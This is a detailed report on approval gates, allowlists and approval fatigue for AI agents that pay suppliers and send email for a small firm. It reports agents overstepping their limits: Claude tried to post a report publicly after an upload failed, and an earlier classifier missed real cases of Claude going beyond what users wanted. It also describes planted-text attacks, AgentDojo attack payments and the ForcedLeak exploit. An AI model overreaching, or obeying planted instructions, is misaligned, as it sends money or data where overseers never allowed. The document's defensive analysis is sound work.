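| The confirmation that the refund went through gets lost | Find out whether it did, and don't send another |

Confirmations of bank transfers can get lost, so a "once" approval should expire when the gate sends the payment, even if the bank never replies. Otherwise, a retry could pay the recipient twice.

Wang also tested the approach on AgentDojo's simulated bank. Only 5 of the 16 ordinary tasks fitted the format, along with 7 of the 9 attacks. The software allowed the five legitimate transfers and refused all 35 attempts to make an attack payment under a policy written for a legitimate transfer. The test used scripted tools and no live model, so it supports the matching logic but doesn't show how often a working agent would need a new approval.

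An approval to share a folder can't be tied to the folder's contents in this way, so the gate could share a copy of the approved files instead. For an email to a group, the gate could include the member list in the hash, so that adding a member requires a new approval.

### When a supplier changes its bank details

A firm's timber supplier of ten years emails to say that it has changed banks. The supplier's name is already in the firm's ledger, so an approver who looks only at the name would see nothing new, but the money would go to an account the firm has never paid. If the allowlist holds account numbers, the gate treats the new account as a new recipient without a special rule. The approval request should then show the old and new accounts side by side, with the date of the change and the message that asked for it.

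PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) describes an urgent request to change a supplier's bank details in which the email looks authentic and the invoice matches a real purchase order. The request could be genuine or from a thief, and approving the payment more carefully doesn't show which. According to the article, a payment can pass every internal approval and still go to the wrong recipient.

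The usual remedy is to check through a separate channel. J.P. Morgan's *Payments fraud and cybersecurity trends to watch* tells companies to confirm transfer requests by calling an authorized contact at the payee, using a phone number from a system of record. Calling the payee is safer than relying on an incoming call, because a thief can phone the company and imitate the payee's voice but can't easily answer the payee's phone.

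The phone number can be false too. *EWS, CoP and VoP*, by Eftsure, which sells supplier checks to finance teams, describes staff who call a number on file that the firm had updated from the same fraudulent email, or who reply to that email. Either way, they reach the fraudster, who has a plausible story about a new banking partner. The ledger should therefore keep old phone numbers with their dates, and the person checking should use one that the firm held before the request arrived.

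At the joinery firm, the assistant can notice that the account on an invoice differs from the one in the ledger, hold the payment and find the merchant's phone number already on file. A person should make the call, and only that person should change the ledger. Once the merchant confirms the new account, the firm should remove the old one from the list.

### Who should approve

| Approver | What they can judge | What they are likely to miss | Usual delay |
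|---|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the task | Whether she wanted this action | A false bill that she already believes | Seconds at her desk, days if she is away |
| An administrator | Whether company policy permits the counterparty | Whether this task needs it | Hours |
| A second person | Whether the request makes sense to someone who didn't start it | Fraud in a document that misleads both people | Hours; longer in a small firm |
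| A reviewing model | Whether the call fits the request and the records it gets | Anything it would have to check outside the computer; planted text may also mislead it | Seconds, at any hour |

The user is best placed to approve an email to a new customer, because she knows whether she meant to write to them. An administrator is a better choice when an "always" answer would apply to several people's agents. Requiring a second approver for a new payee protects the firm against a dishonest employee or a stolen login. The second approver adds much less protection against a false invoice if they see only that invoice, so one of the two should also make the phone call to verify the payee.

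A reviewing model works best as a filter. For example, if the firm had ordered no glass this month, the model could refuse a glass bill or pass it to the owner with a note saying so. Like the model that judges new sites for Chrome's agent, it should see as little outside text as possible, only the call and the firm's records. If the reviewer can also answer "always", it can edit the allowlist, and a single mistake caused by planted text can add a permanent entry.

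### How assistants ask

Developers of general-purpose assistants have adopted approval steps, but these usually depend on the type of action, not on whether the recipient is new. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands or edits files. If the user tells it not to ask again about file edits, the approval lasts for the rest of the session, which is close to approving a task. For a shell command, the user gives a standing approval that permanently covers that command in that project. Users can also write rules to allow an action, always ask about it or deny it, and deny rules override the others.

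In December 2025, Parker described Google's Chrome agent as stopping before it completes a purchase or sends a message, then either asking the user or leaving the last step to them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to ask before actions with real consequences, such as purchases. For some tasks, including sending email, the user also had to watch the agent work.

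This training, like a written instruction, can fail when planted text misleads the model. In Stripe's Link, the wallet issues the approval prompt, so the assistant can't get a card by skipping the prompt.

For agents that use outside tools, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it and let them refuse. It doesn't require this, so a firm has to test each application to see whether it shows the recipient.

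### Trusted payees, name checks and delays

Under the same 2018 regulation, a European bank may let a customer keep a list of trusted beneficiaries. To create or change the list, the customer must pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in at least two independent ways, such as a password and a phone. The bank may skip that step for later payments to anyone on the list.

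The rule sets stricter checks for changing the list than for paying someone already on it, and an agent's list needs the same protection. An assistant with access to the firm's online banking could pay the timber merchant without the owner's approval, but it couldn't make the glazier a trusted payee unless it also had her phone or could read her codes. The exemption has no maximum amount, so the firm would still need a spending limit.

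Banks also check whether a payee's name matches the account. British banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and euro area banks have had to offer an equivalent since October 2025. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that it can't check. The payer can go ahead whatever the answer. After a near match, the payer has to find out whether the account belongs to the supplier or to someone else, because, as Eftsure points out, the bank doesn't say.

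A bank's check that a payee's name matches the account can pass a fraudulent payment if the agent copies both from a false bill, because the thief may have opened the account under the name on the bill. For a supplier the firm already knows, the gate should therefore send the bank the name from the firm's ledger. It should also put the bank's answer in the approval request instead of returning it to the agent, which might respond to a near match by correcting the name and trying again. EU rules let businesses opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch, but a firm whose agent prepares batches should leave it on.

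Checking recipients before payment can stop some improper payments. In fiscal 2026, according to PYMNTS, the US Treasury screened over 1.1 billion federal payments and stopped about 13,500, or roughly one in 81,000. These were worth $175 million and would have gone to ineligible people, many of them dead. The figures don't include bad payments that got through, and the Treasury was checking eligibility, which is easier to look up than whether a supplier really changed banks.

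Delays give people time to discover a fraud. Since October 2024, British rules have let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate. A payee being new isn't enough. A firm can also set its own waiting period. For example, the gate could hold the first payment to any new or changed account for a day after approval and notify the supplier at its old address, though this also delays payments to genuine suppliers. The firm could also send a small test payment, but this helps only if the supplier confirms, on the known phone number, that the money arrived.

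### How companies approve payments

PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers (CFOs) required two approvals or a callback for outgoing payments. Its highlights don't name the survey. The figure may come from PYMNTS Intelligence's *Time to Cash*, which was published in October 2026 and surveyed 100 CFOs at US companies, but it isn't in that report's public summary. If so, sampling error alone would be about ten percentage points in either direction.

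The figure also combines two controls that stop different frauds. Two people can approve the same false invoice, while a callback to the right number would expose it. Eftsure's *New cybercrime report*, a survey of more than 500 finance leaders, measured the two separately. Only 46% used callbacks before paying, and 40% didn't divide payment duties among several employees. Neither survey's figures are specific to payments by agents.

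A study that PYMNTS cites found that 61% of firms used real-time identity signals only for high-value or high-risk payments. If a firm judges risk by amount alone, a thief can get a false account into the records with a small first invoice and send a large one later. Treating every first payment to an account as high-risk would prevent this.

Evidence that these controls work is thin. In *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a PYMNTS Intelligence survey of 150 US treasury and finance executives, 65% of teams with at least partly automated checks reported stopping 90% or more of fraud attempts before a loss. Teams can't count frauds they never noticed, and Bottomline, a partner in the study, sells payment software. Only 12% of the executives strongly agreed that their approval controls kept up with the speed and volume of payments.

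PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 60 CFOs of mid-sized US companies in April 2026 for *When Controls Slow Commerce*. Thirty-three said fraud controls had caused delays that hurt customers or partners in the previous year, 24 of them occasionally and nine frequently. Those nine estimated their losses from delays, errors and fraud at 1.92% of annual revenue, but they are a very small group.

U.S. Bank's *Battling payments fraud* recommends that two people approve every payment. A company with a finance department can do that, but at the joinery firm it would interrupt two of twelve people for each timber invoice, even from merchants the firm has paid for years. The firm would do better to require two people only when an account is new or has changed, with one of them making the phone call. It could then let payments to established accounts go through up to a limit.

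## Friction and how lists get loosened

The joinery firm's gate stops the assistant for every customer, clerk and courier it hasn't dealt with before, and nearly all of them are harmless. Friction is the number of legitimate actions a gate refuses or holds. These refusals and holds delay work and give people a reason to weaken the list.

### From coverage to friction

If the assistant takes *N* legitimate actions a week and the list's coverage (the share whose counterparties are all on it already) is *c*, the gate stops *N*(1 − *c*) of them. A bank transfer has one payee, so its coverage is simply the chance that the payee is listed. An email is more likely to fail because a single unlisted recipient holds the whole message. If each recipient is on the list with probability *p* and a message has *k* recipients, then

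*c* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.95 and three recipients, coverage is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the assistant sends 200 such messages a week, the gate holds about 29. The table shows how holds vary with the number of recipients and the quality of the list.

| Recipients per message | Holds per 200 messages, 95% of recipients listed | Holds per 200 messages, 99% of recipients listed |
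|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 29 | 6 |
| 5 | 45 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 19 |

The formula assumes that each recipient's chance of being listed is independent of the others'. In practice, unlisted recipients tend to appear on the same message. For example, a new homeowner may copy in her husband and her builder when none of the three is on the list. If the three recipients were always either all listed or all unlisted, the gate would hold only 10 messages. If no message ever had more than one unlisted recipient, it would hold 30. The formula's estimate is therefore close to the worst case, and the firm's real figure would be between 10 and 30.

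Answering approval prompts takes little time. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant, and those who had written their own rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt. At that rate, the owner would spend less than five minutes a week on 29 holds. The delay is a bigger burden, because an email held at ten o'clock waits until she next looks at her phone.

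The holds also give her very little practice at refusing. If one fraudulent or mistaken recipient reaches the gate each year, among about 1,500 legitimate ones, she would be right more than 99.9% of the time by approving everything without reading.

### Named contacts or whole domains

The quickest way to reduce holds is to list companies instead of people. Suppose the firm's sixty contacts are twenty homeowners with free-mail addresses and forty people at ten companies, each with 150 mailboxes. The firm keeps the homeowners' addresses and replaces the other forty with ten domains. If that raises the share of recipients already listed from 95% to 99%, the result looks like this:

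| | Named contacts | Homeowners by name, companies by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 60 | 30 |
| People the assistant can write to | 60 | 1,520 |
| Messages held per week | 29 | 6 |

The shorter list admits 25 times as many people. It still keeps out a thief with a new free mailbox, but it lets in one who takes over any of the 1,500 company mailboxes.

The firm can choose, for each of the ten companies, whether to list the whole domain or individual addresses. Listing the domain of a six-person architects' practice admits very few extra people. Listing the domain of a timber merchant with 2,000 staff admits far more, so it is worth doing only if changes among the merchant's clerks cause many of the holds. Payments have no equivalent shortcut, because each entry is one account.

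### How lists get looser

People can loosen a list in several ways, each of which may seem reasonable at the time.

| Change | How it happens at the firm | Who can now get through |
|---|---|---|
| Standing approvals | The owner answers "always" for a courier she will use once | The courier, permanently |
| Whole-domain entries | She lists a supplier's domain after the third question about its clerks | Everyone at the supplier |
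| Exemptions for urgent work | She lets the assistant skip the gate when a customer is waiting | Anyone who can make a request look urgent |
| Entries never removed | Nobody deletes a supplier after the last order | Whoever controls the address now |
| The check switched off | She turns the gate off for a busy afternoon and forgets about it | Anyone |

Standing approvals add the most entries. In the example of 200 messages, about 30 recipients a week aren't on the list. If they are the same 30 people every week, one week of "always" answers ends the holds. If they are 30 new people each week, the list gains 1,560 entries in a year and the holds don't fall. "Always" helps only with people the firm deals with repeatedly, so the gate could offer that answer only after the second or third approval for the same recipient.

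An exemption for urgent work would help thieves, who usually attach a deadline to a fraudulent change of bank details. The firm could send urgent requests to a second person who answers faster, but it should still check them. Old entries are a hazard even if nobody abuses them at first, as ForcedLeak showed with an expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list.

The best figures on loosening come from Claude Code and concern shell commands, not recipients. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do whatever a shell command can. Such a rule is like an entry for `gmail.com`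 on a list of email domains, which allows every Gmail address. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

About 62% of users had also avoided prompts by either clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands or using the mode that bypasses permissions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. These figures are better evidence than a survey because they come from records of what people did. But they may not apply to the joinery firm's owner, who would get about six prompts a day, while a programmer may get dozens in an afternoon.

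### Approval by habit

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. Most of the evidence for it again concerns programmers approving commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a job. That suggests they pay more attention to plans, but people also reject plans over matters of taste, which rarely arise with a single command.

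Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence. An outside research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the owner of a firm. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each command. The decline fits fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start.

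The owner gets about 29 holds a week, so she would need nearly two weeks to see 50. The 5% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for her, but the 17% for fresh testers is not reassuring either.

Independent studies support this, though their methods are weaker. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Of the seven types, the most common was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), which is also the closest to approving a counterparty. The least common was reading secrets or other sensitive files (21%). Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly better at reviewing its actions.

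Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A training session may therefore not be enough to make staff careful. The survey is self-reported, though, and its sample is not representative. Respondents came mostly from LinkedIn posts and a paid panel, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions.

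*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. How closely people checked an agent depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The paper warns that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. It also cites older research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and understood them poorly.

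*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but showed only the command, not its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because people rarely report sessions that went well.

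Oversight habits also change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a programmer can change back, but it is too late to step in once an email has been sent.

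### When fewer prompts did not help

Yan's experiment is a reason to doubt that fatigue is the whole problem and that asking less often would fix it. It is also closer to the joinery firm's case, because its tasks involved email, travel, purchases and private data. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

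The first group approved every action. For the second, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the group for approval. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
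| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules saw 40% fewer prompts than the group that approved everything, but it also blocked fewer unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in the group with its own rules, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when prompted.

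Participants faced those decisions because they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The scripted day never required reading private information, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with any task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose one. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they had marked "never" in a questionnaire before the task and that later reached them as prompts.

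The experiment doesn't explain why people with their own rules approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison also has weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the third group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Participants in that group saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask", and no participant was risking real money. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything was statistically significant.

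Participants in all three groups reported similar levels of control, so the owner can't judge her gate by how safe it feels.

### Shoppers who want the final click

Consumers seem less willing than programmers to give up approval, at least when asked about shopping. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports a survey of American and British fashion shoppers in which 7% would let an assistant buy without approval under conditions they had set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI making purchases for them. Respondents preferred price-drop alerts and comparisons between shops, each chosen by 35%. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned the survey, which covers only fashion shoppers, and they may enjoy choosing products more than people ordering printer paper do.

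Consumers' interest in delegating authority may even be falling. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Helps Danske Bank With Denmark-First Agentic Transaction*, the publication's chief executive, Karen Webster, says its data show a decline in that interest while consumers' use of AI has risen. The article gives no figures.

These findings are consistent with the evidence on habit. Yan's participants also wanted to keep the decision, which is presumably why they chose "ask" so often, but they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Shoppers' survey answers show how they want to shop, but not how carefully they would read the merchant's name on the fortieth purchase.

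PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects consumers to give agents more authority after repeated purchases show that the technology follows their preferences. Claude Code's users behaved similarly. But a run of good purchases shows only that the agent copes with ordinary shops, not what happens when someone plants a fake one. Mastercard's virtual card for agents, launched in September, lets cardholders limit spending, restrict retailers or require approval before checkout. A shopper who approves every purchase has less need for a retailer list, so the list should be in place before she stops approving.

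### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run the list in log-only mode first | Advice from Nylas, without trial data; NOMOS's replay of old transcripts caught a faulty rule |
| Ask only about new destinations | Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts in its own use, with no count of harmful actions missed |
| Have a model review requests | Anthropic's experiment, on its own product and on commands |
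| Ask once about a group of actions | Indirect: users reject far more plans than commands |
| Make lists for each task | Benchmarks of simulated attacks, but no studies of people |
| Remove entries after a set time, or review them regularly | Known harm from old entries, but no measured benefit |
| Ask only above a certain amount | No direct evidence; a small first payment can get a thief onto the list |

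In log-only mode, the software checks each message against the list and records what it would have refused, but sends the message anyway. Nylas's dry run is safer, but staff have to send the real messages themselves. Both show how much friction the list would cause before anyone has to deal with it. Over 14 days, the firm in the example would collect 400 messages. If the gate would have held 57 of them, the true rate is probably between 22 and 35 holds a week, which is precise enough to decide whether the owner can handle them.

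The log also shows how to fix the list. Anyone who appears repeatedly belongs on it, and a "once" approval is enough for a person who appears a single time. Several names from one small company may justify a domain entry. Someone has to read the log before copying names from it, because it includes recipients that the assistant chose by mistake or took from planted text. A two-week log will also miss people who write once a year, such as the accountant and the insurer, so the firm should check the list against a year of sent mail too.

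A list in log-only mode blocks nothing, so the trial needs an end date and someone responsible for turning on enforcement. During the trial, the firm can still enforce the payee list, where mistakes cost more and each transfer has only one payee.

Of the ways to reduce interruptions, asking only about new destinations has the best evidence. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that confines Claude Code's commands to certain folders and approved servers. Commands run without a prompt inside those limits, and the software asks the user when one tries to reach a new domain. In Anthropic's own use, this cut prompts by 84%. The reduction came from the limits on folders as well as servers, so it doesn't predict how many emails a recipient list would hold for approval. Anthropic later called sandboxing high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

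Yan's results showed that fewer questions don't guarantee better answers, so the firm should refuse the cases it can decide in advance. If it has no suppliers abroad, the gate can refuse a first payment to a foreign account without asking the owner. For other requests, it helps if she can make corrections. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that LangChain's interface lets users approve, edit or reject a request. With an edit button, the owner could remove Petra from the staircase reply and still send the figures to the eleven colleagues.

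In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In many of the misses, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted something the user had said, or had approved earlier, as permission for the action. A model reviewing recipients might likewise treat one approval for a glazier as permission for the next payment. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

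The same system handles refusals well. When it blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it turns to the user. This matters because a failure can lead an agent to try a new counterparty. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier stopped it.

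Batching can also save time. If the owner answers twice a day, 29 holds become about ten sittings a week, but a long queue makes her more likely to press an "approve all" button. Grouping holds by job should work better. For example, she could get one question about the three new people on Mrs Okafor's staircase, because she can tell whether those three belong together. A grouped question is closer to a plan, which users do seem to examine. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. The experiment measured only preference, but there is also a practical reason to confirm email earlier, since a confirmation at the end would come after the message had been sent.

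Adding some counterparties for a single task and then removing them keeps the list from growing. The firm could keep its sixty regular contacts on the list permanently and add others only for the length of a job.

Software can also offer standing approvals narrower than "always". Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for one recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient while still requiring approval for new ones. Nobody has tested this. Because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, the software should make the proposal separately and wait for a definite yes. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Its user study had 16 participants, too few to show whether such limits work in daily use. The screening questionnaire asked how often people chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts,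 which suggests that the researchers expected some to admit it.

Software can ignore entries that are too broad. Claude Code sets aside rules that would let any program run when a user switches to auto mode, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. A recipient gate could do the same with a `gmail.com` entry, or refuse to save it.

Expiry works best if the clock restarts whenever the firm deals with the counterparty. With a 90-day limit, a timber merchant the firm pays every month never drops off the list, and the accountant causes one extra hold a year. In the earlier example, where the owner answers "always" to thirty one-off recipients a week, the list would level off at about 390 entries plus the regulars, instead of passing 1,600 within a year.

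People are also less likely to review a long list. At five seconds an entry, sixty names take five minutes and 1,600 take more than two hours. The reviewer should start with domains and with entries the assistant hasn't used since they were added, so the gate has to record who added each entry, when, and when the assistant last used it. Many users don't keep such records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.
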